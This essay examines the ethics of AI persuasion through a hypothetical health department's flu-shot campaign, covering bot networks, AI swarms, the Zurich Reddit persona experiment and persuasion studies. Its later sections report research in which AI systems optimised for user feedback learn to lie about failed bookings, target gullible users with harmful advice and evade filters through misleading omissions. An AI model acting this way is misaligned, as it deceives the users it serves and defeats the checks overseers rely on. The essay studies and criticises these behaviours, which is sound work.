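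At the minimum share, cooperators and defectors are equally common in the long run. Adding more bots raises cooperation, but only up to a point. Cooperation spreads when people copy cooperative neighbors, and if bots fill nearly every position, people have hardly any human neighbors left to copy. Cooperators then can't form clusters, defectors rarely meet anyone who might change their behavior, and cooperation falls back toward half. In simulations with 800 positions and a somewhat lower cost, cooperation peaked when bots made up 40% to 50% of the network. With the cost of 0.4 used above, the formula gives a best share of about half for reciprocating bots, or one bot for every resident.

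A town should not plan on those numbers, because the formulas assume that everyone has the same number of ties, that people copy whoever earns more, and that earnings affect their choices only slightly. In the main version of the model, people never imitate the bots. Fu and colleagues also ran simulations with uneven networks and with bots controlled by language models, but they have not tested the model on people.

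In the 2020 experiment, bots that copied their neighbor's last move did not stop cooperation from declining, but there were too few bots for a fair test of the model. The cost of cooperating was half the benefit, and a player began with about 5.4 neighbors, one of them a bot. For those values, the formula requires bots to make up about 39% of the network, but they accounted for about 18% of a player's ties.

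The equations depend on what the bots give people, not on whether people know which neighbors are bots. The model therefore gives no reason to hide the bots, though real people might behave differently if they knew. It also covers only bots that can give people something of value. Unless the department provides the money, an account in a town's online group can't pay a resident 10 cents for getting a flu shot. It can only post messages, and their effect depends partly on who residents think wrote them.

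### Swarms and synthetic consensus

Schroeder and colleagues define a swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories. The accounts pursue a shared goal but vary what they write and adapt to people's reactions. They can work across several platforms and need little human supervision. Older botnets were often detected because their accounts posted the same text at the same time. A swarm could avoid this because each account would write in its own style and on its own schedule.

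Schroeder and colleagues are especially worried about the loss of independent judgment. A crowd's average guess can be better than an expert's, but only if people guess separately. If Colin reads recommendations from five neighbors, and all five were written by one agent, he has learned only that the agent's owner wants him to get the shot. He may then recommend it to his brother, who hears a sincere opinion from a real person and can't trace it back to the agent.

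There is still little evidence that swarms would change many minds. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign, which people ran by hand, had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its posts. They expect AI to remove some of the limits on such campaigns, but describe this as a risk that depends on how platforms and governments respond.

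One recent simulation supports part of that forecast. Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, describes an artificial social network in which a few AI agents promoted a fictitious candidate to other AI agents. The promoters began to echo each other's posts without detailed instructions, and did so almost as much when they only knew who their teammates were as when they planned together. Since every user was simulated, the study shows how agents coordinate but provides little evidence about whether they can persuade people. The coordination should still worry an honest organizer, because a department that gave its agent several accounts could end up with a false consensus that no official had ordered.

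Schroeder and colleagues also consider whether swarms with good aims could counter malicious ones. They doubt it, partly because people with good aims are "bound by ethical constraints" against deception, impersonation and exploiting emotional biases. A health department ought to respect those constraints, but nothing technical stops it from ignoring them. It might even excuse itself more easily because it is confident that its cause is good.

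False accounts can also do harm after people find out about them. If a local newspaper exposed forty invented residents, people might assume that a real nurse who later wrote about her flu shot was invented too. Schroeder and colleagues warn that users may falsely accuse each other of being bots, or move to private groups and stop talking in public. Either reaction would make it harder for neighbors to have the conversations the campaign relied on.

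### The experiment on Change My View

In November 2024, researchers from the University of Zurich began posting AI-written comments on Change My View, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a mark called a delta to commenters who change their mind. The forum's rules prohibited AI-generated comments, and the researchers did not ask the moderators or users for permission.

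The AI wrote more than 1,700 comments, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Some accounts had invented life stories. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) lists personas of a rape victim, a trauma counselor who specialized in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

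The researchers' unpublished draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes AI replies to 1,061 posts over four months. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Replies from an AI that saw only the post won deltas 17% of the time. The rate was 18% when the AI also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a second model had guessed from the person's earlier Reddit activity. Replies from a model trained on comments that had won deltas won them 9% of the time, compared with about 3% for human comments.

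These figures are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers dropped every post that later disappeared from the forum, which left only 478 of the 1,061. They randomly assigned posts to different kinds of AI reply, but did not randomize between AI and human replies. The system also wrote 16 drafts of each reply and posted the one that another model ranked highest, while the human figure includes all replies, even hasty ones. And people give deltas as a courtesy on a forum where they come to concede points, so a delta may not reflect a lasting change of mind.

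The draft does not mention the invented identities, and none of its comparisons separates their effect from that of the arguments. Someone who awarded a delta may have found the reasoning good, or may have deferred to a commenter who claimed personal experience of the topic. The draft also reports that users never said the comments might be AI-written, which suggests that such accounts can escape notice, at least on a forum where people aren't looking for them.

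The moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers and told the forum's users in April 2025. They complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university's ethics commission replied that it had investigated and formally warned the principal investigator, but had no authority to do so. It considered the risks minimal and the findings important, and thought suppressing them would be disproportionate. Reddit responded more harshly, calling the study an "improper and highly unethical experiment" (Ho, 2025). It also made formal legal demands against the researchers, according to an update to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

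The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rules but defended the study. They argued that people on Change My View ask to hear opposing arguments, that someone on the team had checked every comment for harm, that telling users would have made the experiment impossible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the moderators replied that researchers did not need to experiment on people who hadn't consented. They told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who ask first, and noted that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models were.

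The researchers had good reason to want realism, since people who know they are in a persuasion study may behave differently, and archived discussions can't show how a real person would answer a new comment. But this justifies, at most, hiding that an AI wrote the comments. The team could have done that and still forbidden the AI to invent a biography. Someone reviewed each comment before it was posted, so a person approved the AI's false claim to be a survivor.

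One reader of Retraction Watch's article objected that only the words matter, because everyone on the forum uses a pseudonym. This is a fair description of some discussions. In an example from the draft, people argue about whether schools should pay physics teachers more than English teachers, and a reader can judge whether unequal pay would cause resentment without knowing who raised the point. But a survivor's account of what helped her is testimony, so readers have to trust that it happened. Her story can be true even if she uses a pseudonym.

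### From an open bot to many false people

A bot is easiest to defend when it is clearly labeled as automated and the label names who runs it, but it must also be truthful. Willison recalls that one of Meta's bots, in a post clearly labeled as AI, told a Facebook group that it had a child in a New York school program. The label probably kept most parents from believing that the child existed, but the post still gave them nothing they could use in choosing a school.

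The unlabeled bots in the coloring game are a harder case. They told no lies, and their choice of purple was not evidence about anything outside the game. The people around them responded to real color clashes and finished sooner, which earned them more money. A defender could add that players were free to choose any color and that the bots followed the same simple rule with everyone. The defender could also argue that a label might have spoiled the benefit, since some research has found that people cooperate less when told their partner is a machine. If a bot only changes people's circumstances, and improves them, it is hard to say whom it has wronged.

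This is a good argument for the coloring game, but it is weaker when a bot's behavior gives people evidence about each other. A player in a public goods game who sees a neighbor cooperate every round may conclude that people in this group are generous. If the neighbor is a bot, she has learned nothing about people, and she may then trust someone who will take her money. The 10 cents are real, so the bot has changed her circumstances, but it has also sent her a false social signal.

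The defender also has to explain why the bot needs to be unlabeled. Adding a label does no harm if the bot works just as well with one. If the bot works only without a label, its effect may depend on people mistaking what it is, which is the fault Strudler's test is meant to detect. A label could also weaken the bot for a less troubling reason, such as a general dislike of machines. But people are entitled to that dislike, and a health department shouldn't use deception to get around it.

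Researchers can sometimes avoid deceiving participants by giving a general notice that bots may be present. Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, used computer players without telling the human ones. They write that experimental economists reject such deception in principle, while psychologists accept it when the value of the research outweighs the harm. They suggest that the instructions could have warned that some players might be automated, and doubt that this would have changed the results. Such a notice lets people allow for bots without knowing which players they are. It would be reasonable for a short game that people have chosen to join, but not enough for a neighborhood group, where people talk for years and nobody signed up for an experiment.

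A bot that invents a life story is much worse than one that only fails to disclose that it is a bot, because it offers false evidence while hiding the one fact that would let readers discount it. Excellent arguments don't make up for the lie, and neither does readers' freedom to ignore them. Good arguments can even make the deception more effective, because a reader who finds the reasoning sound has less cause to doubt the story.

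Running many unlabeled accounts is deceptive even if none of them has a life story. Suppose that forty accounts with ordinary names each post one accurate sentence about flu and never mention getting a shot themselves. Readers would wrongly conclude that forty people cared enough to write. Checking the posts one at a time, as the Zurich team did, would miss this. A reviewer has to ask how many accounts the campaign controls and what readers would conclude from seeing them together. Labeling all forty would remove the deception, but they could still crowd out residents who wanted to talk about something else. One account could post the same information.

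In the invented campaign, the department should therefore run a single account in its own name, labeled as an AI, and ask each group's moderators before it joins. The account could answer questions about the vaccine, post clinic times, and connect residents who need a ride with neighbors who have offered to drive. Arranging rides applies the most useful idea from the experiments, which is to change people's circumstances and leave the choice to them. The account should not invent personal experiences, such as a sore arm after the shot, or encourage anyone to avoid a friend who skips it. The department should drop the forty personas, even if their posts are accurate. It can't estimate from the games how many vaccinations this would add, because none of those bots tried to persuade anyone to make a medical decision.

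## Writing and targeting the messages

The department's agent would do most of its persuading in private conversations, where it can choose different words for each resident. More than 100,000 people have taken part in experiments on how well such conversations persuade people. Most of the experiments were about politics, and they usually measured opinions right after the conversation.

### Why AI conversations persuade

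*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, the British project with 91,000 AI dialogues. Each person rated their agreement with a political position, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 language models that tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. Averaged across versions of the experiment, the conversation moved people about 9 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. For GPT-4o, roughly two fifths of the effect remained a month later.

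Of the strategies the researchers gave the models, using facts and evidence worked best. It moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which fits an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and listening, both did worse than the plain instruction, though psychologists favor them. Personal information about the listener, such as age, politics and reasons for their current view, added only 0.43 points.

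The fact-heavy strategy made models less accurate. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but models that made more claims also got more of them wrong. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other strategies. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

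The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The inaccuracy was probably a side effect of producing so many claims. If so, a campaign with a good case could remove its false claims without becoming much less persuasive.

A campaign with a bad case would lose more from an accuracy rule. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. When the AI was free to lie, it could substantially raise or lower belief in them. Simply telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting the theories. Such a rule therefore favors the side with the facts, which for flu shots should be the department.

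In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes in 2024 with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris. The effects were about ten points in Canada and Poland, according to Brewminate. Vargiu and Nai (2025) add in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that the chatbots made less reliable factual claims when they supported right-wing positions.

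These effects are large by the standards of political campaigns. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that AI models persuaded people more than standard campaign advertisements did.

### AI against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Both argued for the same ten British policy positions by text message, and the researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was a human or an AI. The table shows how far each group moved opinions, compared with a chat unrelated to politics.

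| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the researchers paid them to study the issues in advance. During coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

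The AI's lead appears to have come from speed. It replied with about 294 words in less than a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. Listeners could not tell good information from bad, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

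In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a health campaign because it measured a good deed rather than an opinion. But people may give up part of a £1 bonus more readily than they would go to a clinic.

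When the researchers surveyed people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. This is acceptable for a flu campaign, since residents only have to stay persuaded until their appointment, but the department would have to persuade people again next winter.

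The humans in these experiments were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders people already know and trust. Colin might still find Ruth more convincing than any chatbot.

### Covert persuasion and open persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss a topic the researchers chose, which people seldom do in daily life. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that American campaigns experimented with AI texting before the 2026 midterm elections, sometimes to persuade voters. But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is still no evidence that AI persuasion has much effect outside studies.

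For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly divided the users into three groups for eight more weeks. In one group, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them ended with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

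Velez and colleagues then treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance. A more sensitive measure of opinion showed a small effect. The one open conversation moved the vote by 21 points.

This does not show that people resist hidden persuasion, because the covert arguments were also rare and short. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, 40% of the group never saw basic income mentioned. When it did come up, the sentences naming it totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. The researchers also measured the effect of the open chat as soon as it ended, while many of the covert remarks were weeks old by the time the researchers measured their effect.

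Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard more of the arguments but were no more persuaded, so the arguments' rarity does not fully explain their weak effect. An earlier test on the same platform suggests that a hidden slant works better when people are already discussing the topic. Velez and colleagues paid users to talk about social media and secretly told the chatbot to present it favorably to some of them. The effect was about five times that of the later eight weeks of remarks about basic income, and some of it remained after three weeks.

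The department's agent would be in a similar position to the chatbot in that test, because it would begin by talking about flu. If it quietly slanted those conversations, the department could not cite the 1-point result as evidence that the slant was harmless. Even a 1-point effect can matter, because a company whose chatbot has a hundred million users could shift many votes with it.

Users who received covert arguments were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it, even though the researchers had told everyone at the start that they might see persuasive information. Anyone who wants a campaign to have a large effect therefore has a practical reason, as well as a moral one, to be open about trying to persuade people.

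People asking for advice seem more exposed to covert steering. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three AI assistants. Each person worked through made-up financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. One assistant tried to help, another secretly aimed to promote a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of hidden aim plus a set of psychological tactics.

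In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option about 42% of the time with either manipulative assistant and 13% of the time with the helpful one. In the financial problems, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative assistants. With the helpful assistant, it was 28% according to the paper's results and 36% according to its abstract, a large gap either way. A hidden aim was enough to raise the rate of switching, and adding psychological tactics made no detectable difference.

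Most people also found the manipulative assistants helpful, and only a minority mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. In the financial problems, people with lower self-esteem were more likely to switch to a harmful choice. Participants had nothing to lose, and people might be more careful with their own money. Still, the results show why user satisfaction is poor evidence that an assistant has treated people fairly.

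Telling people they are talking with an AI may not weaken an honest campaign. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which some people believed they were talking with an AI and others with a person, though an AI wrote all the replies. Those who believed it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade a machine. This is a good reason to label the agent, but people who don't argue back may also miss a bad argument. The agent could help reduce that risk by asking residents what worries them about the shot.

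### A campaign against ethnic hate in Nigeria

*Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes a real attempt to change behavior across a social network, in which celebrities delivered the message and AI helped choose who would get it. A language model trained on Nigerian posts searched more than 1.7 billion posts on X for hate speech. The researchers then selected users who had posted, reposted or liked at least two posts expressing hatred of a Nigerian ethnic group, and analyzed results for 73,136 of them.

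Jahani and colleagues grouped users who often mentioned each other and randomly assigned whole groups to receive the campaign or not. To look for spillover, they then switched 18% of individuals to the opposite condition, so that some users had many contacts in the campaign and others had few.

For 20 weeks, users in the campaign could receive a 42-second video as a promoted post. In it, seven celebrities from several ethnic groups asked Nigerians to stop posting hate toward other groups because it "contributes to violence and makes us all less safe." The video had seven versions, which differed only in the order the celebrities appeared.

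Users assigned to the campaign made 2.5% fewer hateful posts than the others. X's advertising system showed the video to only 45.8% of them, so if it had no effect on the rest, those who were shown it made about 5.5% fewer. The average user made about four hateful posts a month, so a 2.5% reduction is only about one fewer every ten months. The campaign had no detectable effect on the half of users whose posts had been most hateful.

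Jahani and colleagues estimate that about 75% of the effect lasted through the following four months. They based this on how much of any change in a user's posting during the campaign carried over into the later period, not on a comparison of the two groups after the campaign. The estimate is therefore right only if changes caused by the video last about as long as changes with other causes.

The campaign also reduced total posting by 4.6%. The average user posted about 417 times a month, so this would be roughly 19 fewer posts a month, nearly all of them free of hate. The video may have made people quieter without making them more respectful. A health department that counted only vaccinations could similarly fail to notice that residents had stopped asking questions in the town's online groups.

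The researchers found no spillover between participants, possibly because they had little contact with each other on X. Only about 3% of the accounts they reposted belonged to other participants, and users mostly reposted different accounts from month to month. Seeding a loose network like this one would probably be a poor way to start a chain of influence.

The campaign did affect some people outside the study. Jahani and colleagues followed 400 accounts that participants had often reposted before the campaign began. For each additional percentage point of an account's audience that was in the campaign, participants made 2.9% fewer hateful reposts from that account. Other users made 2.1% fewer, though that result could be due to chance. The researchers calculate that this adds up to an average fall of about 53%, but they extrapolate from the effect of one point to much larger differences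 in exposure. The effects were clear only for accounts that posted relatively little.

Jahani and colleagues think X's ranking system probably explains this indirect effect. When participants stopped reposting an account, the system showed that account's posts to fewer people. The message could therefore limit the spread of hate without persuading anyone who hadn't seen it.

### What the Nigerian users knew

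In the video, the celebrities openly asked people to stop posting hate and gave a reason, and anyone could scroll past it. But they did not say that viewers were receiving the message because of their own past activity, or that viewers were part of an experiment. They also didn't mention the funders, the British government and the World Bank. The main text of the article reports approval by an ethics board but does not mention asking users for consent or telling them about the study.

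It is reasonable to send a message about hateful posts to people who have written them, since the request applies to them. Choosing people because they are easily frightened is different. But the software could misidentify someone. When the researchers checked 50 of the selected users by hand, about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. A message that accused viewers of posting hate would have insulted some of the others.

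On the four test questions, the video does well on reasons and freedom to decline, and nothing suggests that its claims were false. It is weak on openness because it lacked a short note telling viewers that the message was part of a study and that X was showing it to people who had interacted with hostile posts. If most viewers would have ignored the video after reading such a note, the campaign would fail Strudler's test.

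### Which messages are manipulative

Messages that give accurate reasons are the easiest to defend, but an agent can give too many reasons at once. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. If an agent makes 37 claims in 15 minutes, few people could inspect them all in that time.

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims persuade more. Each claim may persuade a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the point that matters to a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The first two are ordinary persuasion. If the third is right, an agent that keeps adding facts could persuade people who haven't weighed any of them. It would then be negligent in Klenk's sense even if everything it said was true.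 A short list of reasons that a doctor has checked is safer, and there are probably too few good arguments for a flu shot to fill a long one. But the short list should still include the shot's limits. In AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026), one of the researchers behind the voter study warns that accurate claims can mislead by omission.

Emotional appeals are not manipulative when the emotion fits the facts. On Noggle's account, this depends on whether the department thinks the person has good reason to feel it. A true story about a local woman of 80 who spent two weeks in the hospital with flu could give other people her age an accurate sense of the danger. If the agent sent the same story to healthy students to make them expect the same outcome, it would be trying to make them more afraid than they had reason to be. The department has little reason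 to take that risk, because in the contest with AI, human persuaders who relied mainly on stories, values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

Tailoring a message to someone's interests is often a way of respecting that person. A resident with asthma has an extra reason to get the shot, and one who once had a severe reaction has a reason to talk to a doctor first. An agent that asks about these can give both residents better advice than a leaflet could. Asking is also better than inferring the answers from other records, because residents then know what information the agent has and can decline to give it.

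Secret profiling would gain the department very little. If personalization increased vaccination by the same 0.43 percentage points it added to political persuasion, which is optimistic, about 26 more of the town's 6,000 unvaccinated adults would get vaccinated. In the Reddit experiment, too, knowing people's personal details made almost no difference.

Tailoring messages to people's weaknesses is much harder to defend. Suppose the agent works out that a resident is lonely and tends to agree with whoever is kind to him. It could send him affectionate messages and say how disappointed it would be if he skipped the shot. The messages would give him no flu-related reason to get the shot, and he would find it hard to refuse because of a feeling the agent had created. The agent would probably also have to hide what it was doing, because few people would keep trusting a department that admitted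 it was affectionate toward them because they were lonely.

Some weaknesses call for a different message. A forgetful resident who wants the shot needs a reminder, and someone who reads slowly needs shorter sentences. Both changes help the person act or understand, and the department could explain them without embarrassment.

Giving different groups different reasons is fine if all the reasons are true and support the same advice. The agent can tell a nurse about protecting her patients and a self-employed plumber about losing a week's work. But it cannot honestly tell anxious residents that side effects almost never happen and skeptical ones that a sore arm is common. At least one group would hear something false or misleading, and because the conversations are private, neither would find out what the other had heard.

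Accurate messages can still give people conflicting advice. In the basic income experiment, the same chatbot was instructed to argue for the policy with 519 people and against it with 903. It could have done so using only true statements, but a company that did this with its customers could not honestly present both arguments as its considered view. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could catch covert campaigns by checking how a chatbot answers the same questions over time. A health department could make these checks easy by publishing the facts its agent may use.

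For the town, the agent should open each conversation by saying that it is an AI, that it works for the health department and that it would like the resident to consider a flu shot. It should choose facts from one short list that a local doctor has checked, including the shot's side effects and limits, based on what the resident says about their health, work and family. It may tell true stories whose danger matches the resident's own risk, but it should not use guesses about loneliness, anxiety or self-esteem. It should ask for objections, offer to book an appointment and stop when someone says no. None of these experiments measured vaccination, so they don't show how many vaccinations this would produce. The figure of about 320 from the Chinese chatbot trial is still the best rough guide, and it depends on residents being willing to talk to the agent.

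## Setting the goal and letting the system learn

The department could give its agent a good list of facts and still end up with a manipulative campaign, because the agent adjusts its messages to raise whatever the department counts as success. If the department counts only how many people adopt the behavior, the agent may start to exaggerate even though no one asked it to.

### How counting adopters rewards exaggeration

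Suppose the agent tries an accurate message about how much protection a flu shot gives and an exaggerated message saying that vaccinated people don't get flu. The accurate message produces 4 adopters per 100 readers, and the exaggerated one produces 6. After sending each to 1,000 residents, the agent has about 40 adopters from the accurate message and 60 from the exaggerated one. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 25. A program that favors whatever has worked best will send the exaggerated message to nearly everyone. If all 6,000 unvaccinated adults read it, it would produce 360 adopters, compared with 240 for the accurate message.

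A language model that drafts hundreds of versions of a message will produce some that overstate the facts, even if nobody intends it. The program then selects those versions because more people adopt the behavior after seeing them. It doesn't need to judge whether a message is true, since it only compares the number of adopters for two versions.

The obvious remedy is to penalize false messages. If the department deducts 3 adopters for every 100 false messages, the exaggerated message scores 3 and the accurate one still scores 4, so the agent switches back. Any deduction larger than 2 would be enough.

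However, the department can penalize only the falsehoods it finds. If p is the deduction per 100 false messages and q is the share of them that a checker catches, the exaggerated message scores

6 − pq,

so the accurate message wins only if pq is greater than 2. With a checker that catches half of the false messages, the deduction has to be more than 4. With one that catches a tenth, it has to be more than 20. If the checker catches none, no deduction is large enough.

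A partly effective checker can also push the agent toward deception that is harder to detect. Suppose a message makes no false claim but omits that vaccinated people sometimes catch flu, and it wins 5 adopters per 100. If the checker looks only for false statements, this message scores 5, higher than either of the others.

A fixed penalty also fails to deter a lie that is effective enough. If the agent later finds a false message that wins 8 adopters per 100, a deduction of 3 leaves a score of 5, and the agent again scores higher by lying. The department can avoid this by barring the agent from sending unapproved claims, however well they work.

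### Whether a system can manipulate without intending to

A natural objection is that a program comparing two totals can't manipulate anyone, because it isn't trying to mislead. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) examine this objection in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* and find that definitions of manipulation by AI depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise its reward in training. The town's agent has an incentive to exaggerate because exaggerating would gain it 2 extra adopters per 100 messages. But a system might never learn a manipulative tactic that would raise its reward, and it could also mislead people without any incentive, for example by imitating manipulative writing in its training data.

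Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Harm is harder to measure, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. A resident who gets a flu shot because of an exaggerated promise is probably healthier for it. But if he catches flu anyway, he may ignore the department's advice the next year.

Carroll and colleagues use a definition of intent that doesn't require a humanlike mind. A system intends a behavior if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. One way to look for intent is to change the behavior's consequences. If the department stopped counting adopters who had read the exaggerated message, and the agent then stopped sending that message, the exaggeration would look like a means to an end rather than an accident. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses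 the same definition to separate systematic manipulation from random errors.

Researchers have not agreed on how to test for intent in practice. Some proposed tests require knowing what a system expects its actions to cause, and a language model has no readily accessible record of this. But if the definition of manipulation leaves out intent, a single misleading reply that a system produced by chance might count as manipulation.

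The philosophical accounts also disagree. Noggle's early definition depends on the manipulator's own ideals, and the town's agent may not have any. But an agent that counts only adopters is, almost by design, negligent in Klenk's sense.

The department doesn't have to settle this dispute, because none of the four test questions is about what the agent intended. A resident who believes a false promise is equally misled whether or not the agent meant to mislead. The officials do have intentions, and if they see from the results that an exaggerated message is winning and leave it running, they have chosen to exaggerate. Carroll and colleagues also insist that designers remain responsible for what their systems do, however unpredictable the systems become.

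### When a campaign changes the people who judge it

The department can't reliably justify its methods by asking residents in spring whether they are glad they got the shot, because the campaign may have changed the beliefs and preferences they use to answer.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health raises satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. She ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this outcome when she first asked for help.

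In another example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he does not want to see. Seeing them once turns him into someone who does want them. The first showing scores −100, because the original Bob judges it, and each later one scores +100, because the changed Bob does. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, converting him gives a positive total from the third showing onward. If it counts only his final opinion, converting him gives a positive score even with a single showing, because his original objection is not counted.

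*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Carroll and others, uses a simulation to show how large the difference can be. The researchers trained one recommender system only to please simulated users and penalized another for shifting the users' preferences. They then scored the recommendations against different versions of those preferences.

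| Preferences used to judge the recommendations | Without a penalty | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those the users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those they would have had after random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Users surveyed at the end would have favored the recommender without a penalty, although they would originally have found its choices worthless. The penalty worked well here, but the users were simulated, so the researchers could calculate how their preferences would change. A department would have to estimate this for real people, and it would face the same problem as with falsehoods that nobody can measure.

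Relying on people's original preferences isn't a full solution either, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and a system that serves only their earlier wishes could hold them back. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for an AI system and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the most cautious goals requires that every version of a person, before and after any change, prefer the result to what would happen if the system did nothing. In Bob's case, the system could meet that requirement only by doing nothing.

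A flu shot is an easier case than Alice's diet, because the campaign mainly needs to change residents' beliefs, not their values. Still, if an exaggerated story frightened a man into getting the shot, he might be glad in spring only because he is still frightened. His approval would be better evidence if he still gave it after learning the real risk and how the agent had chosen the story. The department could also ask residents beforehand what help they want, such as a reminder or a discussion of side effects. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* suggests asking users about a change both before and after it happens.

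The period over which the department measures success also matters. An agent rewarded for this week's bookings gains nothing by protecting residents' trust for next winter. Rewarding it over ten years would give it a reason to preserve that trust, but also time to benefit from slowly making residents dependent on it. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of period removes every incentive for bad influence.

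### What experiments on AI systems have found

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of these problems in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get positive ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one task, the model had to book travel with a tool that failed without the user seeing. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the failure, and after training it often told them the booking had succeeded.

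In another task, users discussed problems such as drug use with a therapy chatbot. The researchers made only 2% of these users likely to reward the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior. After training, the chatbot encouraged such behavior in those users and gave the others appropriate advice. It could use details of their background, such as signs that they were gullible, to tell the two groups apart.

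The researchers tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, the filtering stopped the model from learning to lie, but the model began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Like the misleading omission about flu shots, this tactic could earn the reward without the filter reliably catching it. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little difference between the manipulative models and the original.

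The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that a system can single out a small group without anyone telling it to. They designed their simulated users to reward bad behavior, so the experiment can't show how often real users would. Random checks are less reassuring when the mistreated group is small. If a town's agent mistreated 2% of residents, a random sample of 100 conversations would miss all of them about 13% of the time.

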